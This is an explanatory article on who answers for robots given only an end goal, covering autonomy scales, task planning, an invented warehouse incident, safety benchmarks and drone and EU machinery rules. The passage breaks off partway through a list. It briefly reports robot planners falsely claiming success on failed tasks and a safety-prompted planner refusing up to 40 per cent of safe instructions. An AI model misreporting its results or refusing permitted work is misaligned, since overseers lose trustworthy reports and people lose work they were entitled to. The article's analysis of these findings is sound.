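# Operator responsibility for robots that are given only an end goal

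## From remote control to end goals: the background

Operator responsibility in robotics concerns who must answer for what a robot does. When a person steers the robot by hand, responsibility usually starts with that person, because they chose each movement. Some robots, though, receive only an end goal, an instruction that states the desired result and leaves the steps to the robot. A person authorises such a robot to begin, an act called activation, and the robot then works out its own tasks and carries them out without further commands. If the robot later does damage, perhaps no person chose the movement that caused it.

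Several people and organisations are involved with a robot of this kind. The goal-setter tells it what result to achieve. The supervisor monitors it at work and can stop, restart or redirect it. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use under its own authority, and the manufacturer is the company that made it. Different laws and standards use "operator" for different parties on this list, so the word's meaning depends on which rule applies.

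### One robot, five kinds of command

A mobile robot lifts pallets and moves them around a warehouse. A person who wants it to empty loading dock 4 can command it in at least five ways.

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance, directing its movements continuously or nearly so. An operator moving a pallet with a joystick makes all the important decisions, including how fast to go, where to turn, when to lift and where to set the pallet down, so if it ends up in the wrong place, the operator put it there.

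With waypoints, the person marks points on a map and the robot drives from one to the next, handling the steering and speed itself. The person still chooses the general route, which pallet to pick up and where to leave it, but no longer controls the details of the robot's movement between points, such as how wide it swings round a corner.

A person who assigns a single task, such as "take this pallet to rack 12", leaves more to the robot, which selects the route and the approach. The person picks the pallet and the destination. Because the robot stops when it has finished, the person also decides when the next job starts, which gives somebody a reason to look at the warehouse floor between jobs.

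A task list removes the pause between instructions. The person lists eight pallets and a rack for each, and the robot works through the list. A person still decides where every pallet goes, but makes all eight decisions before the first pallet moves. If someone fills one of those racks while the robot is working, the list is wrong, and the person who wrote it may have left.

A person giving an end goal might say, "Have dock 4 clear by 06:00." They decide the result, the deadline, any limits they think to add, and whether to start. The robot then divides the goal into smaller tasks that it can carry out (task decomposition). Its planning software determines which pallets move, in what order and to which spots. Unless the person has carefully defined "clear", the software in effect determines that too.

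The interface does not reliably show whether an operator is steering a robot or giving it an end goal. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2008), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists joysticks, waypoints on a map, natural language and hand signals as methods of control, and treats the mode of operation separately. For example, an operator can use speech to say "left a bit" or to give an end goal.

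A robot's hardware doesn't show how much its operator controls, because the same equipment can be set up for operator roles ranging from steering the robot to choosing only an end goal. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes a kitchen robot system that people command with an eye tracker and with EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. At the lowest of its three levels, the user steers the robot by eye and issues each action. At the middle level, the user looks at a landmark and the robot drives there alone. At the highest level, the user only selects a food or drink, and the system does the navigation and handling.

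### Supervisory control and the loop

The last four kinds of command can share a structure that engineers call supervisory control, in which a person gives occasional instructions and monitors the machine while it closes its own control loops in between. Closing a loop means repeatedly measuring where things are, comparing that with where they should be, and correcting the difference. A person using a joystick does this by eye, while a computer does it from waypoints onward.

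*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a 1983 workshop held by the US National Research Council's human factors committee, gives an early account of supervisory control. It describes a human supervisor who sets initial conditions, monitors, makes occasional adjustments and receives information from the computer. It also includes a looser form, in which the computer turns a command into detailed actions without immediate feedback to the supervisor. A robot given only an end goal can fit either description, depending on what its supervisor gets to see.

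Two of the workshop's conclusions still hold. The first is that supervisory control reduces manual work but still relies on human decisions and remains vulnerable to errors in them. The second is that such a system can never be completely closed, because the supervisor must be able to set subgoals. By that standard, a supervisor who can stop a robot but cannot tell it to go back and move one pallet first does not have full supervisory control.

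A person's control over a particular action depends largely on what the robot does if they don't respond. With a human in the loop, the robot waits for approval before acting. With a human on the loop, it acts unless somebody intervenes. A British industry code for unmanned ships, described in the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), makes the same distinction. A "directed" vessel acts only on command or with permission, while a "delegated" vessel announces its intention and acts unless the operator objects within a certain time. A "monitored" vessel acts and reports, and the operator may watch. Whether that operator is still on the loop depends on whether they can stop an action in time.

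The term "human in the loop" has no settled meaning. The American Bureau of Shipping, which certifies ships, applies it to systems in which the computer acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time, and even to systems in which the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards. Anyone who finds the term in a manual or contract should therefore check what the robot does when nobody responds.

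### The main scales of autonomy

The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control undersea vehicles and their manipulators from a distance. In the later version that the American Bureau of Shipping adapted, the levels run roughly as follows:

1. The person makes every decision and takes every action.
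2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. The computer narrows them to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
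10. The computer decides and acts alone and disregards the person.

The most important change for responsibility comes between levels five and six, because up to level five nothing happens without a human's approval. Levels seven to nine differ only in what the person learns afterwards. That information comes too late to affect the action just taken, but it makes a good deal of difference to whether anyone can prevent the next one.

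The five kinds of command describe how large a piece of work the robot receives, while the ten levels describe whose consent it needs along the way. A robot given the goal "have dock 4 clear by 06:00" could work out a complete plan, display it and wait for approval, which is an end goal at level five. Another robot could receive a single task, do it immediately and report afterwards, which is level seven. People who argue about whether a robot is "too autonomous" are often arguing about both the size of the work and the need for consent.

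NIST's terminology has four modes. In remote control, as Huang defines it, the person watches the robot directly and steers it continuously. In teleoperation, the person works from sensor feedback and either drives the motors or gives the robot a series of small goals. A semi-autonomous robot operates by itself between interactions, and the person, the robot or both may do the planning. A fully autonomous robot completes its assigned mission within a defined scope, adapting to conditions without human intervention.

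The top mode, fully autonomous, is narrower than the plain word "autonomous", which in the same terminology covers any unmanned system that receives a mission and accomplishes it with or without further interaction with people. A robot that completes its mission after one correction from its supervisor is autonomous in the plain sense, but it has not run that mission in the fully autonomous mode. The phrase "within a defined scope" also raises the question of the robot's operating limits, meaning the places, conditions and uses for which someone has shown that it works safely.

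The NIST roles don't match ordinary usage. The supervisor gives directions at mission level, follows progress and can assign an operator to help a robot in difficulty. The operator does the hands-on work of remote control, teleoperation or semi-autonomous operation. One person may hold several of these roles, but someone who gives a robot an end goal is acting more like NIST's supervisor than its operator. A law might well call that person, or their employer, the operator.

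The third framework comes from psychologists and concerns service robots in homes and workplaces. Beer, Fisk and Rogers, in *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, treat autonomy as the extent to which a robot can run its own processes without outside control. Their taxonomy has ten points between teleoperation and full autonomy, based on how the person and the robot divide sensing, planning and acting. The procedure for choosing a level is more useful to a deployer than the taxonomy itself. The deployer starts from the task and the environment, asks what the robot should do rather than what it can do, and then checks the chosen level against human and technical factors, including trust, the robot's reliability, and situation awareness (the person's grasp of what is going on).

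### Is autonomy a property of the robot?

Many researchers reject the idea, encouraged by all these scales, that a machine is equally autonomous in every situation. Castelfranchi, as summarised in *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making*, defined autonomy by dependence. An agent that depends on another to complete a task is not autonomous from that agent for that task, though it may be for other tasks. The warehouse robot might reach rack 12 without help but need the supervisor every time it meets a closed fire door.

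*Coactive Design*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, divides autonomy into self-sufficiency, the ability to manage a task without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control while doing it. Both vary with task and situation. For example, a robot may navigate by itself, but only in an office. A robot can also have more of one than the other, and this mismatch makes accidents likely. If it has plenty of self-directedness but too little self-sufficiency, it is free to do things that it cannot do well.

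Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz argue in *Autonomy Reconsidered* that Sheridan's levels assume some degree of capability and specify a relationship, namely who is responsible for starting, ending or intervening in the robot's behaviour. A badly designed robot can be at level ten as easily as a good one, because level ten requires only that nobody has kept the right to interfere.

Placing human and robot involvement on a single scale also causes problems. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research papers with autonomy or a related word in the title, abstract or keywords. Of these, 238 used the word only as a label and 235 stated or implied a definition. In 178 of the 235, the definition included how little a human operator is involved while the robot runs. Models built on that idea tend to treat involvement as a fixed sum,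 so that 90 per cent human means 10 per cent robot. Kim and colleagues instead put human and robot involvement on separate axes. A drone swarm can have a great deal of both, while a teleoperated robot has much human involvement and little robot involvement. Separate axes are better for judging responsibility, because a high level of robot involvement does not by itself show that the people around the robot did little.

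Other researchers hold that autonomy is a matter of capability after all, and Goodrich and colleagues give that side a formula to complement the usual levels. Take every course of events that the robot's algorithm can produce, from any starting state, within a time limit; call that set BP, for behaviour potential. Call the part of it that reaches the goal SP, for success potential. Then

Fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

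where the bars stand for the size of each set. A fulfilment of 1 means that the robot always succeeds without help. A thermostat that only has to keep a room at or below some temperature scores 1, although it can do almost nothing else. In a simulation, a robot had to cross a grid from one corner to the opposite one. When its moves went in the intended direction only 40 per cent of the time, the best policy available kept it near the start, because the narrow passages carried too much risk of hitting a wall. With moves that went as intended 90 per cent of the time, a longer time limit and more weight on distant rewards, fulfilment was high.

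The capability side is right that a robot that cannot find the dock does not become more capable because its supervisor leaves it alone. But the formula needs an environment, a goal and a time limit to produce a number, so it does not support a single autonomy rating for the robot. A supplier who says that a robot is "level nine" has told the deployer almost nothing about how it will perform at dock 4 on a wet night with two racks out of use.

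The scales can still describe one function, on one job, at one time. The British ship code allows for this, since its levels may differ between functions aboard the same vessel. For a single decision, such as putting a pallet somewhere unplanned, Sheridan and Verplank's list provides good questions: does the robot need approval, is there time to veto the action, and who is told about it and when? The NIST modes suit an incident log, where someone has to record the robot's mode at 05:40. For publication or procurement, a fuller description is better. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a paper on hospital robots, recommends reporting four things separately: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without input, and who sets goals, approves risky actions, can override and stays accountable. A single label doesn't show the last of these, which an investigator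 will ask about first.

The level of autonomy also affects what people misunderstand. Beer and colleagues describe a 2007 case study in which Stubbs, Wettergreen and Hinds followed a science team using a remote robot to look for signs of life in a desert. At low autonomy, the team did not understand what the robot could perceive. At medium autonomy, they had trouble following what it was doing. At high autonomy, they knew what it was doing but not why. This is only one case study, but one would expect the same confusion about a robot given only an end goal, because it follows a plan that no person wrote.

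### The dock 4 example

In an invented case, a warehouse shift leader tells a mobile robot to have dock 4 clear by 06:00 and authorises the start. While working, the robot changes its plan and puts a pallet in a marked walkway. A remote supervisor overseeing 12 robots gets an alert about the change while busy with another robot. A visiting driver employed by a different firm trips over the pallet and suffers a loss of $100,000.

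The shift leader is the goal-setter here and also authorised activation, though another warehouse might divide these roles. The company that runs the warehouse is the deployer. The driver is what Huang calls a bystander, someone who shares the robot's surroundings without directing it. The remote supervisor was on the loop at best, because the robot sent an alert and did not wait for a reply. If the alert left time for a veto, the move was at level six of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If it arrived after the pallet was on the floor, the move was at level seven, and the supervisor could not have prevented it. Someone might still have cleared the walkway before the driver came through.

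### Four senses of "responsible"

"Who was responsible for the pallet?" is really four questions, and people talk past each other when they mix them.

Something is causally responsible for a harm if it contributed to it. The robot's movement contributed to the harm, as did the driver's own path through the dock and the shift leader's instruction, without which the robot would not have moved. The supervisor's silence may have contributed too. Causal responsibility implies no criticism, and a machine or a wet floor can have it as well as a person.

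Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise, blame or a demand for an explanation. Unlike causation, it depends on factors such as what the person knew or should have known, and what they could have done. A shift leader who had seen this robot use the walkway before is in a different position from one who had every reason to think it never would. Some philosophers argue that certain machines create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody meets the conditions for blame.

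Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone entitled to ask and to impose consequences. It usually comes with a job. The remote supervisor may have to explain the unanswered alert to a manager. If the supervisor didn't answer because the other robot was about to hit a rack, the supervisor is accountable but not to blame.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty, and it does not always require fault. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's wrong, and strict liability requires no proof of fault. The warehouse company might therefore owe the driver money even if no manager did anything blameworthy. A person can also deserve blame for something that no court would make them pay for. The driver or the driver's insurer bears the $100,000 loss until some rule or agreement shifts it.

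A robot can be responsible in the first of these senses. Beer and colleagues insist that it cannot be accountable for detecting its own errors, so a human must be. However, in an experiment Kim and Hinds published in 2006, a robot helped participants assemble Lego, and those who perceived it as more autonomous blamed themselves less for mistakes. The experiment measured people's feelings about mistakes with toy bricks, where nobody was hurt and nothing was owed, so it is weak evidence about warehouses. But it does suggest that a supervisor's sense of having been in charge is a poor test of whether they were.

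Making the duty explicit seems to help. In a 2000 study that Beer and colleagues also describe, Skitka and colleagues told some participants that their performance would not count and others that they would have to justify how they had met the goals. The second group missed fewer of the automation's failures and was misled by fewer of its false alarms.

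## How the robot turns a goal into tasks

A robot cannot act directly on the goal "have dock 4 clear by 06:00", because its motors respond only to commands such as speeds and angles. Software has to turn the goal into those commands, usually in seven steps: reading the goal, modelling the scene, choosing subtasks, ordering them, executing them, checking the results, and replanning when something goes wrong.

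### From the sentence to the movement

The software converts the goal into conditions it can test, such as "no pallet is on dock 4" and "the time is before 06:00". If the shift leader didn't mention keeping walkways open, the plan includes that condition only if somebody built it in elsewhere or the software adds it from general knowledge.

The software also models the scene by combining a stored map with data from cameras and other sensors. The result is a set of facts: pallet 7 is on the dock, rack 12 is empty, and the strip of floor by the wall is free. The planner has no other information about the warehouse. If a colleague filled rack 12 ten minutes ago and no sensor has registered it, the plan will still send a pallet there.

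The planner then chooses subtasks that should together make the goal conditions true, and puts them in order. Each subtask has to leave the world in a state that the next one can start from. *MoMaStage* (2026), a planning method for mobile robots with arms, addresses cases where a robot completes one skill but leaves the wrong conditions for the next. For example, a warehouse robot might store pallet 3 correctly but block the only aisle to pallet 4's rack in the process.

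During execution, the system has to determine when each subtask is finished. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) gives every subtask a test about the state of the world, such as "the can is in the trash". This is easier to check than "the robot placed the can", because software needs only a single image instead of a sequence. If the robot runs out of time on a subtask, the system marks that subtask as failed and goes on to the next.

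Other systems retry, make a new plan or give up. In one set of simulated household tasks in *Stage by Stage* (2026), 69 runs failed. The planner reported that it was stuck in 64 of them and falsely claimed success in four. A robot that stops and reports a problem is a nuisance for a deployer, but much safer than one that keeps trying to find a way to finish.

### When people write the subtasks

In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, people write down the permitted ways of splitting a task before the robot starts work. They describe each action that the robot can carry out directly, with its preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and its effects (what becomes true afterwards). They also write methods. A method names a larger task, the conditions under which the robot may split it in a certain way, and the subtasks that result. For dock 4, an engineer might write:

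```
Task: clear a dock
  Method:    for each pallet on the dock, store the pallet

Task: store a pallet
  Method A:  if its own rack slot is free,
             lift it, drive to the slot, put it down
  Method B:  if another rack slot is free,
             lift it, drive to that slot, put it down
  Method C:  if no rack slot is free but a floor area is,
             lift it, drive to the floor area, put it down
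```

The planner starts with the goal and the current facts, and then repeats a simple procedure:

1. Take the first task on the list.
2. If the robot can do it directly and its preconditions hold, add it to the plan and update the facts.
3. If it is a larger task, find a method whose conditions hold and replace the task with that method's subtasks.
4. If nothing fits, return to the last point where another method was available and try that one.
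5. Stop when the list is empty or no alternatives remain.

Updating the facts is simple arithmetic on sets. If *s* is the set of facts before action *a*, then the predicted set afterwards is

s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where del(a) contains the facts that the action makes false and add(a) those that it makes true. Lifting pallet 7 deletes "pallet 7 is on dock 4" and adds "the robot is holding pallet 7". By repeating this calculation, the planner can work out a whole job before the robot moves.

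An HTN planner can use only the methods people have written for it. Without Method C, the robot would report that it had no plan when the racks were full, and the shift leader would have to deal with a delay at the dock rather than an injured driver. If Method C exists and its "floor area" includes walkways, an investigator can find the line and probably who wrote it. However, people have to anticipate every situation they want the robot to handle.

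*An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, by Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues, describes a similar approach for a robot arm that services an experiment bay. One hand-written entry covers replacing crystals. It requires the bay to be open, has the robot replace the crystals while a person monitors a display, and lists "crystals replaced" as its effect. A middle layer of the software stores the practical ways of achieving each goal, and the designers expect it to try them all before giving up. That persistence is useful when a bolt sticks, but in a full warehouse it takes a robot from Method A to Method C without any fault in the program.

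### When a model proposes the subtasks

Many current robots use a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes in images, instead of written methods to break a goal into subtasks. The model proposes the subtasks in words, and a learned policy carries them out. The policy is software trained on recorded demonstrations to turn camera images and a short instruction into movements.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) works in this way. When a user tells the robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London, its planning model can look up the itinerary and the weather forecast, with the user's permission, and issue an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage", even though the user never mentioned a jacket. The action model divides that instruction into steps a few seconds long, such as picking the jacket up from the wardrobe. An end goal is convenient because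 the robot fills in the unstated steps, but this is also how a walkway can get into a plan.

The developers tested the system on eight long tasks with two types of two-armed robot. It often scored near 80 per cent for progress, while the action model without the separate planner reached at most 44 per cent. The total failure rate was 22 per cent: 9 points for wrong plans or instructions, 4 for ending a subtask too early or too late, and 9 for actions the robot could not complete. When the developers kept the same action model but used a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the planner, the failure rate rose to 44.5 per cent, with planning errors accounting for 25.5 points.

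A deployer who installs a new planning model is in effect running a different robot, even if the hardware stays the same. Changing the action model can matter even more. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), success on long tasks ranged from 47 to 58 per cent depending on the planning model, and from 8 to 52 per cent depending on the action model.

*Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) judged that robots were unlikely to perform entire operations alone in the near future, and that automating smaller tasks such as suturing was more feasible. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) automated one stage of gallbladder removal, the clipping and cutting, which the dataset *ImitateCholec* divides into 17 tasks. The robot has a high-level policy that issues instructions in words and a low-level policy that moves the instruments. The high-level policy produces both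 a task instruction and a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". It also sets a flag that determines which of the two the low-level policy receives. In one run, the clip applier moved toward both tubes at once, and the high-level policy redirected it to a single tube.

*SRT-H* (2025) trained the robot on about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 pig gallbladders, some of which began with a deliberate mistake and showed how to recover. The robot then succeeded on all eight new gallbladders, which were outside the body, without human intervention. Eight is a small sample, though. A robot with a true success rate of 69 per cent would still succeed eight times in a row about one time in 20. There is also a little evidence from live animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a learned policy completed an appendectomy in three of four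 live rabbits. In the fourth, a joint-limit safeguard stopped the arm before the policy could act.

Long jobs remain difficult for robots. *LADDER* (2026) measures how performance changes as a tabletop job grows from one subgoal to ten, where a subgoal is a single pick-and-place action such as putting a carrot on a plate. It has 145 tasks and 2,024 simulated runs per system. A learned policy given the full instruction succeeded in 85.4 per cent of runs with one subgoal, 26.9 per cent with two and none with five. With a planner and a visual check after each attempt, the success rates were 80.2, 58.4 and 8.3 per cent.

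If every subgoal had the same chance *p* of success and failures were independent, a job with *n* subgoals would succeed with probability pⁿ. At 80.2 per cent per subgoal, a job with five subgoals would succeed 33 per cent of the time, which is four times the actual rate. Longer jobs include some harder kinds of instruction, which may explain part of the gap, but a supplier's success rate for single tasks is a poor guide to how well the robot will do when given an end goal.

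The best system on *LADDER*, which used the GPT-6 Astra model to call ready-made movements instead of a learned policy, succeeded in 62.0 per cent of all runs. In separate tests of the planning models, the best model split instructions correctly 93.1 per cent of the time, but none got every fact about the scene right in more than 70.8 per cent of cases. The high planning score may not carry over to robots given only an end goal, because nearly all the instructions named each object to be moved, so the planner was mostly dividing up a task list. A robot told to clear a dock must also work out what counts as clear and where everything should go.

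Engineers can combine written rules with a model's choices. *SurgeCount* (2026) is a robot system that puts used surgical sponges into a counting tray so that staff can account for each one before closing the wound. A vision-language model selects the next skill, but it must follow a protocol written by people, which specifies the permitted sequences of skills and a visual check for each skill. A warehouse version would let a model choose any storage place that a manager had approved.

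### Where the walkway entered the plan

Suppose that eight pallets stood on dock 4 and that the robot had stored six of them by 05:40. Its plan tree, with the goal at the top and smaller tasks branching off below, might look like this:

```
Have dock 4 clear by 06:00
|
+-- 1. Find the pallets on dock 4            done
+-- 2. Store pallets 1 to 6 in their racks   done
+-- 3. Store pallet 7 in rack 12             failed at 05:40, rack full
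|      |
|      +-- Replan: find another place for pallet 7
|             +-- Another rack               none free
|             +-- Wait for rack 12           would miss 06:00
|             +-- Nearest free floor         selected
|                    +-- Select a spot       <== WALKWAY CHOSEN HERE
|                    +-- Drive to the spot
|                    +-- Put pallet 7 down
|
+-- 4. Store pallet 8 in rack 14
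+-- 5. Check that dock 4 is clear            passes
```

The shift leader wrote only the goal at the top of the task tree. The walkway appears four levels below it, on a branch the robot added after it started work. The deadline also contributed, because without it the robot could have waited for someone to empty rack 12.

Step 5 passes because Dock 4 is clear. A check on the goal condition cannot detect harm that the condition doesn't cover, so the robot will report success, and a manager who looks only at completed goals will think the night's work went well.

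### Four sources of an unwanted subtask

The tree shows where the walkway entered the plan but not why the planner accepted it. There are four possible causes, and different people could have foreseen each one.

Perhaps nobody told the robot to keep walkways clear. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) includes misspecified goals among the causes of accidental harm by robots. The shift leader could have foreseen the problem if they knew that the robot sometimes puts pallets on the floor. Careful wording helps, but few people will list every place where a pallet must not go each time they want a dock emptied. The deployer was better placed, because walkways are a permanent feature of the site and one standing rule would cover every goal. The manufacturer could also have foreseen the problem, at least in general terms, since any company that sells warehouse robots knows that people walk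 in warehouses.

If the robot's model of the scene is wrong, it may have a rule and never apply it. For example, the painted lines marking a walkway may have worn away, or the map may be older than the walkway. The robot's record of its own work can also be wrong. *τ0-VLA* (2026) deliberately corrupts such records during training so that the planner learns to repair ones that lag behind the robot's real progress or run ahead of it. People can introduce errors too. Kortenkamp and colleagues warn that someone who takes over part of a job may forget to secure a fastener or leave a tool at a slightly different angle. Their robot looks for an item again if its information about the location is old.

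The manufacturer should know from testing how often its robot misreads a scene, and the deployer should know when somebody has repainted the floor or moved a rack. A shift leader who has never seen the robot's map is unlikely to foresee an error in it unless the robot has made the same mistake before.

The planner sometimes makes a bad choice even when it has the right rule and the right facts. An HTN planner that works correctly cannot ignore a written precondition, so any bad choice it makes is one that people allowed. A language model can ignore one. Its developer can estimate how often it will plan badly but not which pallet it will get wrong. The deployer can foresee roughly what it learns from the developer's disclosures or its own trials. It would be unreasonable to expect the goal-setter to predict a particular error, but a deployer who knows that the planner fails in 9 per cent of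 cases can predict that errors will happen.

The fourth source is replanning after activation. The original plan may have been faultless, so even a careful review by the person who authorised the start might have found nothing wrong. That person could have foreseen that the robot might replan, if told that it does, but not that it would end up on the walkway. The manufacturer determines whether a new plan may include kinds of step that the old one did not, such as leaving a pallet on the floor. The deployer can require approval for those steps if the product allows it. Only the remote supervisor could have learned of this step as it happened, and they were busy with another of the 12 robots.

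Replanning explains when the step arose but not why the planner accepted it, so it usually occurs together with one of the other three sources. To find out why, someone has to check whether the robot's data contained the walkway and a rule barring pallets there. If the map did not show the walkway, the model of the scene was wrong. If the map showed it but there was no such rule, the constraint was missing. If the data contained both, the planner chose badly. At dock 4, the most likely explanation seems to be a missing rule plus a late replan, which suggests that the deployer is more responsible than the shift leader.

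### How often planners produce unsafe plans

Some safety tests give the robot an obviously dangerous instruction and record whether it refuses. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), SafeAgentBench has 750 household tasks, 450 of them hazardous, and planners refused only 5 to 10 per cent of the hazardous instructions. Getting a planner to refuse more instructions is easier than getting it to refuse only the unsafe ones. In *MADRA* (2025), prompting a planner to reason about safety raised its refusals of unsafe instructions from almost none to 85 per cent, but it also refused up to 40 per cent of the safe ones. Having several models debate the risk worked better, with the system refusing 92 per cent of unsafe instructions and successfully carrying out 73 per cent of safe ones.

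These results have limited bearing on dock 4, where the instruction was harmless and a refusal would have been a fault. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match because it gives planners ordinary household jobs in surroundings that contain hazards. Its 243 task instances have, on average, about 12 hazards and 96 objects each. In one, the planner has to microwave a slice of potato when there is a metal spoon in the microwave, one of the plates is metal and one of the potatoes has expired. Every task has at least one safe solution. A simulator checks each action for danger, then checks whether the robot has left anything unsafe behind, such as a stove that is still on.

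The planner receives a complete and accurate description of the scene and produces its whole plan at once. That rules out two of the four sources (a wrong model of the scene and replanning) and leaves unstated constraints and bad choices. The researchers also varied how much they told the planner about safety, which helps separate those two. The table shows results for four of the nine models. The first column of figures comes from a separate test in which the model judged single actions. The other columns show the percentage of plans that both achieved the goal and avoided every hazard.

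| Model | Unsafe single actions recognised (%) | Safe success, no safety guidance (%) | Safe success, written guidelines (%) | Best safe success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 99.2 | 35.8 | 67.5 | 78.2 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 96.4 | 25.9 | 44.9 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4 | 25.1 | 43.2 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 31.3 |

Without safety guidance, Gemini-3-pro achieved the goal in 93 per cent of tasks but did so safely in only 36 per cent. A deployer who counted only completed tasks would have missed most of the unsafe plans. Written guidelines nearly doubled the model's safe success rate, so many of its unsafe plans arose because nobody had stated the constraints. Examples of safe plans and an instruction to review its own plan raised the rate further, but more than a fifth of its plans still failed or were unsafe. The guidelines hardly helped Qwen3-32B. Whoever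 writes a robot's standing instructions can therefore greatly affect its safety, but how much depends on the model.

The table also shows that all four models identified more than 90 per cent of unsafe actions when shown them one at a time, yet often included such actions in their own plans. With the most safety guidance, 62 per cent of Gemini-3-pro's unsafe runs were unsafe only because of what the robot left behind at the end. A pallet left in a walkway would be a hazard of this kind.

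The nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer planners may well do better. Other tests cover parts of the problem that *CAPSafe* leaves out. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) requires the planner to find hazards in images while pursuing a household goal. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic alongside its Gemini Robotics 2 models in July 2026. That test covers how a robot's planner handles safety and uncertainty.

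Most of this testing takes place in simulated homes, and none of these figures shows how often a particular robot will block a particular walkway. A deployer can measure that by borrowing the *CAPSafe* design. The deployer would use goals that shift leaders really give, set up the site or a simulation of it with full racks, worn floor markings and tight deadlines, and count the runs in which the robot both finishes the job and leaves nothing dangerous behind.

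## Assigning roles before the robot is deployed

At dock 4, it was probably nobody's job to write a rule about walkways. A deployer can prevent that kind of gap by assigning roles before the robot starts work. When one person steers a robot with a joystick, that person watches the surroundings, follows the site's rules, judges when to stop, and answers for the result. When nobody steers, different people can take over those jobs, and the law has to specify which person or company counts as the operator.

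The word "operator" is not enough to identify someone's role, because laws define it differently. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), an operator is anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine. In the EU's AI Act, the term covers the provider of an AI system, its importer and its deployer, among others. In Texas's law on delivery robots, the operator is normally the business that runs the robot. Someone who cleans the robot could therefore be an operator under the Machinery Regulation but not under the other two laws.

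Lawmakers have tried four main solutions. They wrote most of the rules for drones, cars and pavement robots, so few apply to warehouses, but a deployer can borrow from all of them.

### Moving responsibility from the pilot to the company

Part 107, the US rules for small drones, puts one person in charge of each flight. This remote pilot holds a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has the final say over the flight and is directly responsible for it. Unless the FAA grants a waiver, the pilot must be able to direct the aircraft, must keep it in sight and must fly only one at a time. According to the trade site DRONELIFE, the individual pilot bore this responsibility even when flying for a company, and company-wide waivers had to be in one person's name.

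That arrangement suits a pilot who steers, but it works much less well for a delivery company where one employee oversees 20 drones that follow routes chosen by software.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight. DroneXL (2025) quotes the agency's reasoning that, as drones become more autonomous, "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease". The proposal has no pilot. Instead, a company would hold a permit for lower-risk flights or, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains, a certificate if it used larger aircraft or more of them. Another law firm, Pillsbury, describes this as shifting responsibility for the flight from the individual to the company.

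The company would still have to assign specific jobs to specific people. According to an FAA fact sheet, an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including whether flights meet the rules and whether staff have the right training. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate. The company would designate the operations supervisor (Autonomy Global, 2025).

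The main argument for this change is that the company chooses the software, trains the staff and decides how many aircraft each person watches, so it can correct problems that no individual pilot could. But critics can object that people easily ignore a responsibility that belongs to everyone, and Skitka's experiment on accountability supports this main objection. Part 108 requires specific positions inside the company, which partly addresses the problem.

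The flight coordinator's powers are more of a problem. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) describes coordinators who would give high-level commands rather than steer, and reports industry objections. A coordinator who saw a drone drifting towards a crane might be able to order it to land or return home, but not to move three metres to the left. If neither command was safe, the duty to intervene would be of little use.

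If a similar rule covered warehouses, the company running dock 4 would be the operator. The remote supervisor would resemble a flight coordinator, and a site manager would probably be the operations supervisor. Giving the robot a goal would not by itself give the shift leader a role under the rule.

Part 108 is not yet in force. Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, and the agency missed the deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). On 8 December the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs was still reviewing the rule, which it had received on 10 July. For now, a US company that wants to fly small drones beyond the pilot's sight generally needs a waiver under Part 107 or some other special approval.

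### Giving a supervisor defined powers

The Machinery Regulation, which covers the design and construction of machines sold or used in the EU, will replace the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Part 3 of Annex III has rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which means mobile machines with a mode in which all essential safety functions work without constant operator involvement. The rules distinguish a driver, who is responsible for the machine's movement and may guide it by remote control, from a supervisor, who is responsible for overseeing it.

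"Where relevant", the manufacturer has to build in a supervisory function, a device through which the supervisor can receive information and give limited orders from a distance. The European Union's requirements for it are quite specific:

- The supervisor must have a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its travel and working area.
- The machine must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention.
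- The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
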